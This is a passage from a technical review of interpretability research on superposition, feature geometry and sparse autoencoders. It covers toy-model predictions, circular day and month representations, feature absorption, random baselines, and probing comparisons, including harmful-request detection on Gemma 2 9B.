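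Liu and colleagues first used a modified version of the 2022 toy model to work out how superposition should affect the loss. In their version, some features are more common than others, and a training setting controls how many features the model stores. If it stores only the most common ones, the loss comes from the features it leaves out and depends on how common they are. If it stores all of them, the loss comes mainly from overlaps between features. The average squared overlap in m dimensions is about 1/m, so the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, unless a few features are far more common than the rest.

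They then examined four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors did fall roughly as 1/m. For the loss, they fitted the formula

L = C/m^α + L_0,

where L_0 is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the size of the model. They found an exponent α of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. With this exponent, doubling a model's width removes about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on size. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

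Anyone can compute the overlap directly from the models' weights, but it doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and by the Welch bound, no arrangement of so many vectors can have a much lower average. The result mainly shows that the token vectors aren't bunched tightly together. Tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for concepts. A model has to be able to output every token, so training favors giving each one a vector, whereas the model could fail to represent a rare concept at all.

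The link to the loss is less direct. Within these families, wider models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues don't know how the loss depends on the number of layers. They expect the processing in the layers to contribute about as much to the loss as the overlaps do. An exponent near 1 is therefore consistent with their explanation, but other causes could also produce it.

### Polytopes in random data

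The toy models predicted that features would form regular shapes, and work on language models has reported shapes of a different kind. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to categories such as "animal". In their theory, the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Hierarchy appears as right angles, so that, for example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal". They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

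In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and obtained similar results from random data.

The polytopes are the simpler case. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in thousands of dimensions almost never lie in one plane.

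The right angles are less obvious, but a simplified calculation shows how they can arise. Suppose that the vectors of 100 animal words all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as random vectors in a large space nearly are. Let A be the average of all 100 vectors and B the average of the 20 that belong to birds. Only a word's dot product with itself contributes, so

A · A = 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100

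A · B = 20 × (1/100) × (1/20) = 1/100.

The dot product of A with B − A is therefore zero, so the two are exactly perpendicular. Any 20 of the 100 words would give the same right angle, whether or not they were birds.

Golechha and colleagues' reply shows that these tests can't detect a geometry of categories in language models, because they give a positive result even when there is nothing to find. The models may still have one. Even if training had produced Park and colleagues' polytopes, they would be weak support for the toy models' shapes. Features in the toy models form triangles and pentagons because they have to share too few dimensions, while four concepts in a space with thousands of dimensions have plenty of room.

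A proper test would measure each feature's share of a dimension and check whether the values cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5. But the formula for that share includes the feature's overlap with every other feature, so calculating it requires a full list of the model's features, which nobody has.

### When overlap helps

In the standard account of superposition, interference is noise that a model keeps small and removes with a ReLU. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this account is incomplete for realistic data because real features are correlated.

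Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same texts. A model can represent them with two vectors in the same direction, each of length √½. When both words are present at strength 1, the reading for "Christmas" is ½ from the word itself plus ½ from "December", which gives the correct value of 1. This takes smaller weights than two perpendicular vectors of length 1, because the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. Many models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours this kind of solution. But if "December" ever appears alone, it produces a false reading of ½ for "Christmas".

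Prieto and colleagues took text from Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage, so that the features were known and their correlations were real. They trained the 2022 toy model to compress these lists of words and reconstruct them. With only 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with.

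The older picture still applies in some conditions. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations followed a circle. The model arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to the opposite pairs familiar from 2022 and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, the features no longer overlapped.

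Correlations also affect which features end up next to each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between features across ten small models trained under each set of conditions, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match between two models. For six features in two dimensions, the average score was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the correlations were global. Without correlations, the arrangement in a given training run is largely due to chance.

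These results come from small models, and reconstructing a list of words is a much simpler task than predicting text. But they can explain two observations about language models that the main toy models, whose features are independent, can't. Sparse-autoencoder latents with related meanings tend to point in similar directions, and some ordered concepts, such as the months, form circles. The 2022 experiments with correlated features hinted at the first of these, since features that occurred together received similar directions when dimensions were scarce. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that sparse autoencoders also mix correlated features together when too few latents are allowed to be active.

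### Circles for days and months

The toy models also assume that each feature is a single number along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Two numbers might just be two separate features (latitude and longitude, for instance, could be independent), so the researchers required that no rotation could split the feature into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

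Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features with more than one dimension. If a feature fills a plane, an autoencoder is likely to cover it with many latents that point in similar directions. They therefore grouped latents by direction, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the result. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. These three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score of irreducibility. The larger model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

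To test whether models use these circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the task.

They then changed the position on the circle in Mistral and Llama. For the days, a linear probe learned to map the activations to

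(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

where d is the number of the day. To turn Monday into Thursday, the researchers moved the point to Thursday's angle and replaced everything else in the activations for that word with an average over all the prompts. Only the circle could then tell the model which day the question was about. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all the activations from a prompt about Thursday. Of the measurements described here, this is the best evidence that a model uses a particular shape, because it changes the shape and observes the effect on the answer.

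The model may represent days and months in a circle without adding them by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?" in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. The months form a circle there too, but the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than calculating on a cycle of 12. It adds using general-purpose number features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. For example, a feature that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. The circle may therefore represent which month the question is about, while the addition happens elsewhere in the model.

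### Seven spokes

A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that the days form clusters with nothing between them in ordinary text, but that "very early on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea in more detail, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

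They moved the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, which resembles seven separate states more than a continuous scale. They then tried prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them by similar amounts to the time of day. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

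Gupta and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty between two days produces activations that lie between those of the two days. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre. They describe the representation as seven spokes.

A spoke is close to the original idea of a feature, because it is a single direction along which distance represents strength. Seven spokes in a plane would be seven overlapping features in two dimensions, much as in a toy model. This would not explain the calendar order, but correlations of the kind that Prieto and colleagues studied could. Gupta and colleagues examined only the days of the week, which are discrete, and they note that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

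### Curves for counting

Counting is a more natural place to look for a continuous representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the line already has and determine whether the next word will fit.

The researchers found that the character count lies along a curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. On a straight line that had to reach 150, counts of 40 and 41 would be hard to distinguish. Separate directions would make them easy to distinguish but use 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions keeps nearby counts close together and still lets later layers tell them apart.

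T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* followed the same approach in open models. Individual sparse-autoencoder latents were most active at one position in the line and less active on either side, so together, many latents cover a curve. Automatically written labels often missed these latents' role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer that learned to break lines in synthetic text. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed, showing that the model came to depend on it.

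Engels and colleagues explain that the circles they found contradict only one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each feature lies along a single direction. Activations can still be sums of features, because each point on a circle is a vector that can be added to other features. They propose a version of superposition in which many small groups of dimensions, instead of single directions, are nearly perpendicular to each other.

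Nobody knows how common multidimensional features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare, whether most of them have more than two dimensions, or whether their search had missed them.

The predictions of the toy models have fared very differently in real models:

| Prediction | Finding | Confidence that it holds in real models |
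|---|---|---|
| A layer represents more features than it has dimensions | Phrases share neurons in early layers (Gurnee and colleagues, 2023), and token vectors far outnumber dimensions (Liu and colleagues) | High, but nobody knows how many features there are |
| Important features get their own neurons, while others share | Some middle-layer neurons seem to respond only to one language, while early neurons respond to many phrases | Moderate |
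| Features form regular shapes, such as pentagons | Similar polytopes appear in random data (Golechha and colleagues), and nobody can yet measure features' shares of a dimension | Low |
| Interference is harmful and has to be removed | Correlated words help to reconstruct each other in a small model (Prieto and colleagues) | Moderate for independent features, low for correlated ones |
| Each feature has one direction | Days and months form circles (Engels and colleagues), though the days may be seven separate spokes (Gupta and colleagues), and character counts form a curve | Low as a universal rule, but it may hold for many features |

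## Tests of whether sparse autoencoders recover real features

Even if superposition is real, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could fail to recover the underlying features. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found them, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Researchers have therefore looked for other tests, starting with artificial data whose features they know.

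### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and generated data points by adding up about 20 of them at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data. They tested four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

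In the more realistic version of the data, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

The SAEs found almost only the most common features, which explains much of the gap. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the variance without finding most of the features.

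This doesn't explain the results for the other version of the data, in which all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

A rough calculation shows that an SAE doesn't need the true directions to reconstruct data well. For any point in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, so that direction accounts for 0.34², or about 12 per cent, of the point's squared length. If each further direction accounted for the same share of what was left, 20 directions would cover 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92 per cent. An SAE would do worse than this because it picks all its latents in one step, but it can still get a good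 score.

SAEs did better in Conjecture's 2022 report, recovering nearly all the features of artificial data, but those data were much less crowded. According to the compressed-sensing bound, ignoring its constant, recovering k active features out of n takes about k ln(n/k) dimensions. By this estimate, Conjecture's data needed about 23 dimensions and had 256, while the data of Korznikov and colleagues needed about 101 and had 100. The newer test is therefore close to the limit of what is possible, but not beyond it, since TopK found nearly every feature when all were equally common.

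Other synthetic tests fit this pattern. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training method, GBA, recovers nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. The harder test had the same number of features per dimension, but here only three features are active at a time, so the bound requires only about 22 dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues mathematically that SAEs generally can't recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse, and supports this with a small experiment on 20 features.

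Real features are also correlated and form hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic benchmark with both properties, and found the same disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of the latents. SAEs with a more powerful encoder, Matching Pursuit, used the interference between features to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark with 100 active latents, all four explained at least 84 per cent of the variance. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the others.

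### SAEs with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that kept some of their random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
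- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found real features, fully trained SAEs should easily beat these baselines. For BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
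| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would give 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. In a separate test, a language model used written labels to predict when latents would be active. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

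Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across both models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen baseline can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent that reaches 0.6 could have learned a great deal about the feature. The encoder can learn freely in this version too.

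The frozen encoder is a stricter test. Its labels were much less accurate overall, but about 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7, even though random weights determined what they responded to. Some readable latents evidently come from a large dictionary and structured data. As Korznikov and colleagues also conclude, good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They criticise how researchers evaluate SAEs but don't reject SAEs themselves.

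### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model label a sample of latents and tested the labels on texts with marked tokens. Chen later found shortcuts in this kind of test.

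The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model mostly overlapped. As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

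A random network can produce readable latents because it still turns each token into its own consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can pick out this pattern, and a latent that responds to a single token is easy to label. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those latents were more abstract. In the random models, most latents remained specific to one or a few tokens.

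SAEs on trained models therefore did find something that SAEs on random models didn't, but the label scores did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what a model has learned. They recommend that researchers routinely compare against a randomised model and measure how abstract the latents are.

### Changing only the random seed

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least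 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

Only 42 per cent of the roughly 33,000 latents were shared between runs, and only 30 per cent were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs raised the share of matched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared latents had better labels on average, but some unshared latents were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

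Overlap was higher for older ReLU designs than for TopK, fell as dictionaries grew, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of latents recurred, so the low figures don't apply to every SAE. Still, the decline with size makes it seem less likely that larger dictionaries would converge on one list of features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the instability look less serious. Across many models and SAE designs, the researchers found that the latents that recur between runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions from one run to the next.

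The circles for days and months show how this could happen. Many different sets of latents could cover the same plane about equally well, so two SAEs could represent it with different latents. Paulo and Belrose also suggest that different runs might break up multidimensional features differently.

### What larger dictionaries add

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

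Adding some latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Adding others made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated something the smaller dictionary already represented. Leask and colleagues could usually tell the two kinds apart by checking whether the smaller dictionary had a latent with a similar direction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest dictionary, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

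Larger dictionaries also split the latents of smaller ones into more specific latents, which is known as feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the pieces, and the finer distinction may even be useful.

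Some latents in larger dictionaries combine several latents from a smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. If both have a value of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination. If the blue-square latent points halfway between "blue" and "square", it gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information.

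To look for latents that combine several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their dictionaries. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The decomposition explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

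Larger dictionaries add, split and recombine latents. Leask and colleagues found no size at which this stopped, but they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

### Feature absorption

Combining latents can also make a latent stop responding to examples of its own concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. It happens when one feature implies another. For example, "short" always starts with S, so a latent for words that start with S may stop responding to "short".

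Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If both features have strength 1, the activations for "short" are **a** = **s** + **w**. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On "short", both have a value of 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is

0 + λ(1 + 1) = 2λ.

Now suppose the second latent's direction is (**s** + **w**)/√2 instead. With a value of √2, this latent can reconstruct "short" by itself, and the loss is

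0 + λ(0 + √2) ≈ 1.41λ.

On other words that start with S, the first latent works as before. The second dictionary therefore saves about 0.59λ whenever "short" appears and loses nothing elsewhere. An SAE's encoder can easily compute these values:

f_1 = ReLU((**s** − **w**) · **a**)

f_2 = ReLU(√2 **w** · **a**)

On "short", these give 0 and √2. If the activations are just **s**, they give 1 and 0. The first latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short". Designs that limit the number of active latents also encourage this solution, because "short" now needs only one active latent instead of two.

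Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could be active only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific latent. The latent for the general feature still had exactly the right direction, so a test that compared only directions would have missed the problem. It therefore helps to also test when latents fire, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does on synthetic data.

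The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although a linear probe can detect the S there and the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's, but it is about five times as active as the S latent normally is, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction shared with the probe, setting it to zero had little effect.

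Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. They studied only the first letters of words, so the rates may differ for concepts that matter more for safety.

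Absorption weakens the case for dictionary learning even if its main premises are true. The features in Chanin and colleagues' toy data are discrete, sparse and linear, and they are not in superposition. The SAE still fails to recover them because one feature implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog".

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Part of the reconstruction error comes from information the SAE fails to capture. When the "make sure" latent, found in the 1,536-latent SAE but not the 768-latent one, was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE also did worse on inputs that activated other latents new to the larger one. The synthetic tests support this too, because the SAEs in them missed mostly rare features.

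Larger dictionaries recover some of this information, but with diminishing returns. When Leask and colleagues increased the number of latents from 768 to 98,304, the error fell by 58 per cent. The first doubling reduced it by 18 per cent and the last by only 6 per cent. Many rare features could cause this slow decline, as could structure that doesn't consist of sparse directions, and nobody can yet say how much of the error comes from each. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and others showing that not all of the error is linearly decomposable.

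The error also includes mistakes about features the SAE has found, such as values the sparsity penalty has made too small. Researchers often add the whole error back when they change a latent, as Anthropic did for Golden Gate Claude. This preserves the model's normal behaviour, but some of the computation then passes through the error, which has no labels.

### Better designs and a more modest goal

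Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to prevent absorption by training nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, the next does so with additional latents, and so on. Suppose the smallest contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". On "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the S latent is active and 2 if it isn't. Absorption now adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction.

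Matryoshka training fixes a specific problem but doesn't make SAEs recover features in general. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones, and overall they recovered features as poorly as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs did much better on synthetic data, but on Gemma their random baselines were still competitive with the fully trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues addressed a different weakness by combining latents from several runs, which made new SAEs more stable without reducing their explained variance.

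Another reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a practical way of dividing up the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Any dictionary may help explain why a model gave a strange answer if it suggests a hypothesis that an experiment on the model then confirms.

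This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original goal. Elhage and colleagues wanted a full list of features so that researchers could rule out certain behaviours, and a list that changes with the random seed and dictionary size can't support that. Korznikov and colleagues add that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time. If only groups of latents correspond to something in the model, interpretations of single latents may be wrong even when the dictionary as a whole is useful.

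## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

The claim that SAEs are useful in practice needs its own evidence. One way to get it is to test whether an SAE does better than a simpler method on a task that matters outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. This doesn't require a list of the model's true features. Such comparisons were rare until 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites only three earlier studies in which SAEs helped with such a task, each a single example, and two in which they didn't.

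### Classification on 113 datasets

A linear probe learns one weight for each dimension of a layer's activations. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions per layer, so a probe trained on 20 labelled examples has far more weights than examples and can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help in such cases. If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them can fit fewer chance patterns.

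The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as picking out basketball players by name or telling front-page headlines from others. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and passed the layer 20 activations at the last token through Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those latents alone. The baselines were logistic regression and four other common methods, all applied to the raw activations. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

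With this many methods and tasks, SAE probes would win some comparisons by luck. The team therefore chose methods as a practitioner would, picking the one with the best score on validation data and only then evaluating it on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes among the options, and used the difference in test score to measure what SAE probes add.

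SAE probes added nothing on average. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5 per cent of the data. In separate experiments, the team flipped up to half of the training labels and changed the kind of text between training and testing. Validation data are unreliable for choosing between probes in both situations, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average. The core results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

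One of the failures has a clear cause. A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The latent isn't active on the French phrase at all, which its label didn't indicate, so its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French.

The design may be slightly unfair to SAEs because all the tasks used the same layer, and a concept could have its own latent in one layer but not in another. A probe on the raw activations is less affected by a badly chosen layer because it can combine many weak signals.

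### Gains that disappeared

In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used a single dataset and pooled each latent by taking its highest value across the prompt's tokens, which lets a probe use information from anywhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on a random selection of their datasets. SAE probes now beat the baselines on 19.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token. But the baselines still had only the last token to work with. Anthropic had pooled its baseline too, by taking the maximum of each dimension of the activations, which works poorly because single dimensions usually have no meaning of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens matter:

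score = Σ_t w_t (v · x_t), where w_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t denotes the activations at token t. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and the direction v measures the concept at that token. SAE probes beat this baseline on only 8.7 per cent of the datasets.

The selection had 60 datasets, so the drop amounts to at most seven of them. But the team repeatedly found that SAEs looked promising until someone worked equally hard on the baseline. An earlier write-up of the project had been much more positive.

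Newer SAE designs scored slightly higher on probing tasks, but the improvement across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind made SAEs a lower priority partly because of results on a single safety-relevant task. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and some harmless prompts combined alarming text with an innocent instruction. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested whether the probes still worked on 3,850 examples from other datasets with different jailbreaks.

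An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and classify new prompts of the same kind. On the shifted prompts, these probes did distinctly worse than the linear probe, though the team had predicted they would do better.

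One possible reason was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, this lowered the AUC by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the shifted prompts, where the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. With the chat-trained SAE, the AUC still fell by 0.039. The reconstruction evidently loses some information that helps a probe classify the shifted prompts.

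The result slightly understates what SAEs contributed. While examining latents that separated the two classes, the team noticed one that activated on question marks, because some harmless examples contained questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, and removing them also helped the linear probe.

### What the probing studies test

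Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions people drew from these experiments. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable latents, he would not necessarily expect probes on a few of those latents to generalise much better than ordinary probes.

This could happen even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has separate latents for violence, weapons, theft, threats and hundreds of other things that make a request harmful, but none for harmful intent itself. A probe limited to 20 latents must leave out most of them, so it may fail on a new dataset where the harm takes other forms. A linear probe on the raw activations can combine them all.

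Marks thinks the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He thought the reasons for expecting this were fairly weak to begin with. A negative result therefore counts against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar, and Smith and colleagues write that they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data.

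Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that the size of the gap still matters. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs are poor.

Marks is right about the probes that use only a few latents. Their failure refutes the practical claim that current latents are a better starting point than raw activations for detecting something a researcher can already label. It is much weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's own features. But his objection doesn't apply to the probes on the reconstruction, which can use everything the SAE retains. A perfect decomposition would lose nothing, so a loss of 0.048 is direct evidence that these SAEs are incomplete.

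### Steering with 500 concepts

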